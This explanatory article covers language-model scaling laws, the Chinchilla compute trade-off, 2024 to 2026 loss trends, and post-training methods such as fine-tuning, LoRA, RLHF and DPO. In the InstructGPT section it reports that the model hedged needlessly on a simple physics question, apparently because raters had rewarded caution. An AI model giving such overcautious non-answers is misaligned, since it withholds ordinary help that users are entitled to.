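OpenAI had some idea in advance of how much GPT-3 would gain from its larger size. In January 2020, a few months before the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements on Transformers ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the table of token vectors. The loss fell along smooth, simple curves as the models grew, and developers have used such curves to plan pretraining runs ever since. But the first version of the curves led several companies to build models far too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

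### Loss as a power law

The curves are power laws, which means that multiplying one quantity by ten always changes the other by the same percentage. The 2020 paper gives three:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss on text held out from training, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in FLOP. The first law applies when text is plentiful, the second when the model is large enough, and the third when the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training text. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on the text and the tokenizer.

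Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of 16%. Ten times the text lowers the loss by 20%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute and 2.38 with a hundred times. Returns diminish quickly but predictably, and the 2020 team saw no sign of the trend ending. For a given number of parameters, deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones had similar losses.

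A simple rule connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Running a Transformer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and computing the gradient takes about four more, so training takes about six. The table applies this rule to GPT-3 and to two models from DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND | Developer's own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
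| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ | 6.31 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 5.76 × 10²³ |

The rule is approximate and leaves out some operations, including part of the attention mechanism. DeepMind's papers give different figures for Gopher's compute, and the Chinchilla paper puts it at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as Chinchilla's. These differences are small compared with the gaps between generations of models.

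Under this rule, a developer who doubles the size of the model with C fixed has to halve the training text. The 2020 team concluded that most of any extra compute should go toward a larger model, with model size N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text D only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute would then train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text.

### Gopher: the same text, a larger model

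Gopher's design followed this advice closely. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described six Transformers with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the largest of which is Gopher. All six trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had, so comparing them shows the effect of size with the amount of text held constant. Gopher was hard to train because its parameters and the optimizer's running totals filled 2.5 TiB of memory, while each chip core had 16 GiB. The team had to spread every copy of the model over many chips.

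The training text, MassiveText, is a collection of 2.35 billion English-language documents. During training, 48% of the tokens came from web pages the team had selected, 27% from books, 10% from an existing web corpus, 10% from news, 3% from computer code and 2% from Wikipedia. The team filtered out low-quality and repetitive pages, removed near-duplicates, and dropped documents that overlapped heavily with the tests. Each round of cleaning improved the model. Training used only about an eighth of the tokens in the collection.

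Rae and colleagues tested the family on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best published score from other language models on about 81% of the 124 tasks that had one. It did especially well on tests of knowledge and reading. It scored 71.6% on the high-school questions in RACE, compared with 46.8% for GPT-3. On MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to astronomy, it scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. Larger models were also better at checking facts and recognising toxic language, but they were more likely to continue a toxic prompt with toxic text.

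Scale helped much less with mathematics and logic. Gopher, which is about 2,400 times the size of GPT-1, answered 83% of MMLU's marketing questions correctly. It answered only 25% of the abstract algebra questions and 24% of the high-school mathematics questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

That result has not lasted, so weak mathematics is clearly not a permanent feature of models that begin by predicting text. The test was part of the problem, because Rae and colleagues chose tasks on which they could compare the probabilities of given answers, and Gopher had to pick an option at once, with no room for working. In 2022 Google researchers trained a 540-billion-parameter model further on mathematical and scientific text and let it write out its steps. By taking the most common answer from many attempts, they raised the record on MATH, a set of competition problems, from about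 7% to 50%. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, for a model that had already helped to solve long-standing open ones. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for that model, so its score doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

### Chinchilla: a smaller model, more text

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom had worked on Gopher, revisited how to divide a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

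In one of their three methods, they picked a compute budget and trained models of many sizes on it, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that 6ND stayed the same. The loss plotted against model size forms a U. It rises on the left because those models are too small to make use of all their text, and on the right because the models see too little text for their size. The bottom of the U is the best size for that budget. The team repeated this for nine budgets and found that the best N and the best D grow at about the same rate, roughly as the square root of C. For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

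They also fitted a formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is never fully predictable, since nobody can know which name a novelist will give the next character. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having seen a limited amount of text. The 2020 laws had no term like E, so on paper their loss falls all the way to zero.

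Putting the three models into the formula shows where each one lost ground. (GPT-3 used different text, so its row is an estimate for a model of its size trained on DeepMind's data.)

| Model | E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

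Limited training text added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited model size did. An infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have had a loss only 0.052 lower than Gopher's, while Chinchilla's is about 0.056 lower with similar compute. Gopher used 60% more compute than GPT-3, and its loss is about 0.01 lower.

The formula also gives the best division of compute between parameters and tokens. With C fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the loss in proportion to a × A/N^a, and the missing tokens raise it in proportion to b × B/D^b, so the loss is lowest where these two quantities are equal. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.070, so training a slightly smaller model on more text would have lowered the loss about four times as much as it raised it.

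The published constants are slightly off. They imply that even Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, which disagrees with the team's other two methods. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from the paper's charts and refitted the formula. They got an E of about 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which make Chinchilla's model size and amount of training text almost balanced. On either fit, ten times the compute, divided well between model size and training text, removes roughly a third of the loss above E.

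DeepMind tested the result on one large run. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. On the high-school part of RACE, it scored 82.3% against 71.6%. On BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks that researchers contributed, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The team also changed the optimizer and the mix of text a little, but those changes are unlikely to explain gains of this size.

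The large models of 2020 and 2021 were undertrained. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 on fewer than two and Gopher on about one. Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was trained on about half a token per parameter. DeepMind estimated that a model of Gopher's size would have been the right choice only with 17 times Gopher's compute and nearly 6 trillion tokens.

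Why the 2020 paper reached a different conclusion is less clear. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed its learning-rate schedule, which was the same length for every run and so made short runs perform worse than necessary. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and found that the schedule was not essential to explaining the gap. They traced it to three other choices: leaving the output layer out of the compute count, warming up the learning rate for too long in small models, and using the same optimizer settings at every size. These choices caused small errors in small runs, which grew large when the results were extrapolated.

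Chinchilla's ratio minimises the compute needed for training, but running the model afterwards also takes compute. A smaller model uses less compute for every token it reads or writes, so many developers now train on well over Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, was trained on more than 150 tokens per parameter. Developers can use the formula to calculate how much extra text makes up for a given reduction in size.

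### What a lower loss predicts

A lower loss is valuable only insofar as it predicts what a model can do, and forecasts of capabilities are much weaker than forecasts of loss.

The loss is easy to forecast. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss on internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

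In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of the hard cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. MMLU was one. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, models of up to about 10 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while the largest were far above it. (Gopher's family has nothing between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so even a steady rise there would look like a leap.)

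Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per token it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. Accuracy per token rises steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, arithmetic scores improved smoothly instead of jumping.

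This explains a lot, but the jumps still matter, because a program that is 90% correct usually doesn't run. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tests on which partial-credit scoring did not remove the threshold. They trained models of several sizes and found that models with equal loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On several tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, and then began to climb.

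Another problem with multiple-choice tests is that a model can achieve a lower loss without changing its answer. The loss measures the probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next, while the score also depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong options.

So a developer can predict quite accurately what loss a larger training run will reach, and can often predict its score on a benchmark where smaller models have already begun to improve. If all the smaller models still score at chance, the developer has no trend to extrapolate.

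### The apparent stall of 2024 and 2025

By late 2024, many people thought that more pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the models that followed were often cheaper to run but did not seem to be built on much stronger base models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that December that pretraining in its existing form would end because there is only one internet to train on. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* of growing evidence that the approach "may be hitting a wall", with companies turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

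Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show that the flat stretch was real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025. The models still became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that merges many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

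The flat stretch in loss does not show that larger runs had stopped working. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, was the exception. Its loss was clearly lower, at about the level that GPT-5.5 reached a year later. The scaling laws predict loss from compute and text, so if a company goes two years without a much larger or better base model, its loss will stay flat whether or not the laws still hold.

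### The loss curves of 2026

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the series in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of the methods in modern AI are ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He therefore proposes tracking the quality of the predictor and using it as a basis for shared safety standards. He measures that quality by log-perplexity, which is another name for the pretraining loss.

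According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. They are far below the formula's E of 1.69 because OpenAI measured the losses on code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

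*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out files from OpenAI's codebase. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted trend lines to the models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

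The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The range is wide because the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, then barely moved for most of three years. A straight line fits that period poorly, so the slope before the break depends heavily on the method.

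There are also doubts about the measurements. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. In the earlier example, "The cat sleeps" had a total loss of 9.21, which is 3.07 per token with three tokens but 2.30 if a tokenizer splits the same text into four. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and hide some of the progress after GPT-4. That could exaggerate the flat stretch, but it wouldn't produce the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

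Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code than older ones, so a test on code would overstate their general progress. Ivanov's study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, counts against this. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the losses of 19 reasoning models on three mixes of web text, code and other material, all newer than anything the models had trained on. The losses on the three mixes were closely correlated, and the results were the same whichever mix he used. OpenAI's training mix may have shifted more than those models' mixes did, but anyone making the objection now needs to provide evidence for it.

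Data from a second company would help more, and Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. It appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves can't show whose base models are better.

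This supports an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's break. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model from around March 2026, close to the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim certainty. It also fits Anthropic's steadier curve well. If it is right, much of the acceleration is a delayed gain, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

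The series plots loss against time, so it cannot show whether the improvement came from larger runs or better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis, which would separate the two. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI used more compute, but if they lie below it, the company has learned to get a lower loss from the same compute, and further gains could come without larger runs.

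### Why the capability scores show no break

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a jump in model capabilities at the point where the loss may have started to fall seven times as fast, though such a change might be expected to produce one. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff suggest that a model's score depends both on its base model and on how well it uses additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer. In OpenAI's models, reasoning improved from 2024 to 2025 while the base model did not, and in 2026 the base model began to improve again. Together, these uneven trends could produce a fairly steady rise in scores. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its research notes get less review than its full reports.

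Ivanov's data make the idea plausible. The base model's loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in capability scores among the 19 models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open-weight models overall. Roughly half of the recent progress in those models therefore came with better prediction, and the rest came mainly from post-training and longer reasoning. Ivanov warns that the split may be different at the leading closed companies.

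Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, writes that loss is an excellent research tool, which researchers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a great deal but hardly changed the loss.

Loss is also a poor guide to which abilities come next. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks many rapid advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. But OpenAI noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The date of the next threshold is uncertain too. On METR's fitted rates, going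 from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the 2026 pace and almost three years at the earlier one.

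## How a pretrained model is changed by further training

A lower pretraining loss makes a model better at continuing text, which is often not what its user wants. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. This is a sensible prediction, since a page with one writing exercise probably has others. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, wrote the story. That training, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used about 13,000 sample answers, some rankings of the model's own answers, and less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

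### Why a small dataset is enough

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much training data pretraining replaces. They trained Transformers of many sizes on Python code, starting some from random parameters and others from models pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When fine-tuning data is scarce, that extra amount, D_T, follows a power law:

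D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters in the fine-tuning dataset and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. D_F^α is then 9.7 and N^β is 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on text has replaced roughly 475 times as much Python as the fine-tuning dataset contains. (The formula is a fit across many runs. The curves for this particular case put the figure nearer 1,000.)

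Ten times as many parameters would multiply D_T by 2.4, but ten times as much fine-tuning data would multiply it by only 1.5. Pretraining therefore helps most when the model is large and there is little fine-tuning data. The content of the pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which makes D_T in the same example almost four times as large.

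The evidence for the law is narrow, since Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target language and only next-token prediction. The law also fails when data is plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models of about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first, as if pretraining had fixed their weights in a poor configuration. The team called this ossification and did not establish whether it affects large models. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The formula includes a "transfer gap", a part of the loss that only fine-tuning data, not more pretraining, can reduce.

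A second line of evidence concerns how much of the network has to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models while allowing themselves very few adjustable numbers:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained parameters, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the parameters. Training adjusts only z. The researchers looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning, and called it the task's intrinsic dimension.

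RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to reach the 90% bar on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a similar test with about 363,000 training examples, it needed 774. The bar is fairly generous. RoBERTa-Large scores about 91% on MRPC after full fine-tuning, so the bar is near 82%, and always answering "yes" would get about two thirds right. Still, it is remarkable that a couple of hundred numbers can achieve this at all when they push the network in directions chosen at random.

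Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily, meaning the model needed less adjustment to learn them, although pretraining included none of them. Intrinsic dimension also tended to be lower in larger models, which helps explain why BERT-Large did so well on datasets of a few thousand examples.

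### Supervised fine-tuning on instructions

The simplest way to teach a base model to answer requests is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers usually compute that loss only on the tokens of the answer.

The first large collections for this purpose, FLAN and T0 in 2021, reused public language tests, with an instruction added before each item. Models trained on many of these tasks at once improved on tasks outside the collection. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. On requests from OpenAI's customers, the resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 13,000 sample answers.

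The likely reason is that public tests favour tasks that are easy to mark. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favours OpenAI's own data, because most of its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. But that advantage also shows that, in practice, examples that resemble the intended use can be far more useful than a larger number that don't.

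It is less clear how often to repeat the examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained on theirs 16 times. The loss on held-out answers began to rise after the first pass, but people still preferred models trained for longer. But in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that on four narrow business tasks, answers stopped improving after about two passes and the models became worse at following instructions in general.

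### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory for GPT-3 and leaves a separate 350-gigabyte copy for each task. The low intrinsic dimension of language tasks suggested a cheaper way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the pretrained weights and train a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

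W′ = W + BA

where A and B are much smaller matrices. Much of GPT-3 consists of square matrices 12,288 numbers wide, each with 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million, entries. At rank 4, A has 4 rows and 12,288 columns, and B has 12,288 rows and 4 columns. Together they have 98,304 entries, so LoRA trains one number for every 1,536 in W.

A reduces the incoming vector from 12,288 numbers to 4, and B expands those 4 back to 12,288. The layer adds this correction to W's output. The correction can change the output in only four independent directions, however long training lasts. B starts at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. After training, the developer can add BA to W so that the model runs no slower than before.

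Rank-4 LoRA, applied to two matrices in each layer of GPT-3, produces a 35-megabyte file per task. A hundred adapted models take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. In tests by Hu and colleagues, LoRA lost almost no quality compared with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 scored 73.8% at turning questions into database queries, while LoRA scored 73.4% or 74.0%, depending on the rank. LoRA scored 2 points higher than full fine-tuning on MNLI. Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to work for every task, however, and gave the example of a task in a language that was not in the pretraining data.

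Later studies mostly agree on where the limit lies. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the added matrices could absorb, when it was applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, and in some cases when training used large batches. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar limit. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning on instructions but not in continued pretraining, where a model learns from a large body of new text.

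O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that adapts models for business customers, ran 72 matched comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning on ordinary fine-tuning tasks. They used models of up to 32 billion parameters and 5,000 training examples for each comparison. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Most users would give up the last 2% for LoRA's savings. LoRA also needs a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher, so anyone who reuses the full fine-tuning rate will underestimate LoRA.

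Thinking Machines found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 correction matched full fine-tuning. Marking an answer correct or incorrect provides about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 correction to a model with 8 billion parameters already has 3 million adjustable numbers.

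*Judging the Judges* (2026) is a counterexample. It compared three versions of a reward in which AI judges score open-ended answers against a list of criteria. Full fine-tuning scored between 0.296 and 0.330, depending on the reward, while rank-32 LoRA scored 0.295 with all three. LoRA apparently could not make use of the better rewards, which is hard to reconcile with rank 1 being sufficient for mathematics. Even when the two methods score equally, the resulting models can differ: *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

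### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good answer to every prompt. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier, and preference training uses these choices. Its original form has two steps.

The first is to train a reward model, a copy of the language model whose output layer gives a single score instead of token probabilities. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its loss is

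−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

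In the second step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of the logarithm is the divergence between the two models, and β sets how much it costs. With the β of 0.02 used for InstructGPT, an answer that has become 100 times more probable loses 0.02 × log 100, or 0.09, from its score.

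*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this term. First, the reward model learned from answers typical of the starting model, so its scores are reliable only for similar answers. Without the term, training would find strange answers that score well by mistake. Second, the term preserves variety, since the model could otherwise learn to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

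The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The second answer's probability rises to 0.65 if β is 1, and to 0.93 if β is 0.5. In this formula, training reweights answers the starting model could already give, so an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

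Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to find a shortcut. Solving it for r expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))

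At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's probability halves, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The developer needs only a file of pairs and ordinary gradient steps, without a separate reward model or new answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering in dialogue. DPO's weakness is that the pairs are usually fixed in advance, so nobody judges the new kinds of answer the model begins to write as it changes.

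### InstructGPT

OpenAI put these steps together in early 2022, and the sequence of fine-tuning, preferences and reinforcement learning is still visible in the Olmo 3 recipe. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions. The work went as follows:

1. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
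2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on them.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards higher rewards.

The team did this with GPT-3 models of three sizes. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

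The small model was more useful than the large GPT-3 but not more capable. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, compared with 78% for the large model. It had gained a tendency to do what the prompt asked, which mattered more for customers' requests than the additional knowledge of a model 135 times its size.

Truthfulness improved as well. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

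The results for toxicity were weaker. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no improvement. One would expect this from the training, because the contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues considered this obedience to users perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

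Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the human judgments used to train it. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure. The researchers suspect that contractors had rewarded cautious answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so "human preferences" here means the average judgment of one small group, mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

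Some of what InstructGPT learned generalized beyond its training data. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, but the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues showed this only with selected prompts and did not measure how often it worked.

Further training took much less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. These figures don't include the contractors' pay. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has also since become a much larger part of post-training.

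### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data does not exercise. Each gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch, but that loss does not measure the step's effect on other abilities, such as translation or arithmetic. Howard and Ruder chose ULMFiT's learning rates cautiously, as an early defence against this damage. The InstructGPT paper reports unusually clear measurements of it, and the table gives the zero-shot scores for the models with 175 billion parameters.

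| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | The same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0: answer from a paragraph, or say that it has no answer | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: count and compare facts in a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| QuAC: answer a series of questions about a text | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| HellaSwag: choose how a description continues | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
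| RTE: does a passage support a claim? | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, because they give developers a reason to prefer the model without this further training. To reduce the losses, they continued some pretraining alongside the reinforcement learning. For every answer the model wrote, it also trained on eight passages from GPT-3's original data, with the usual next-token loss. Scores mostly recovered on three of the four tests where they had fallen, but barely recovered on the fourth, DROP. People rated the answers nearly as highly as before.

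Penalizing divergence from the starting model more heavily worked less well than mixing in old pretraining text. On the smallest model, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, sharply reduced the reward and did not eliminate the benchmark losses. A plausible explanation is that the divergence term compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts and does not directly limit how the model changes elsewhere, whereas old pretraining text covers many subjects.

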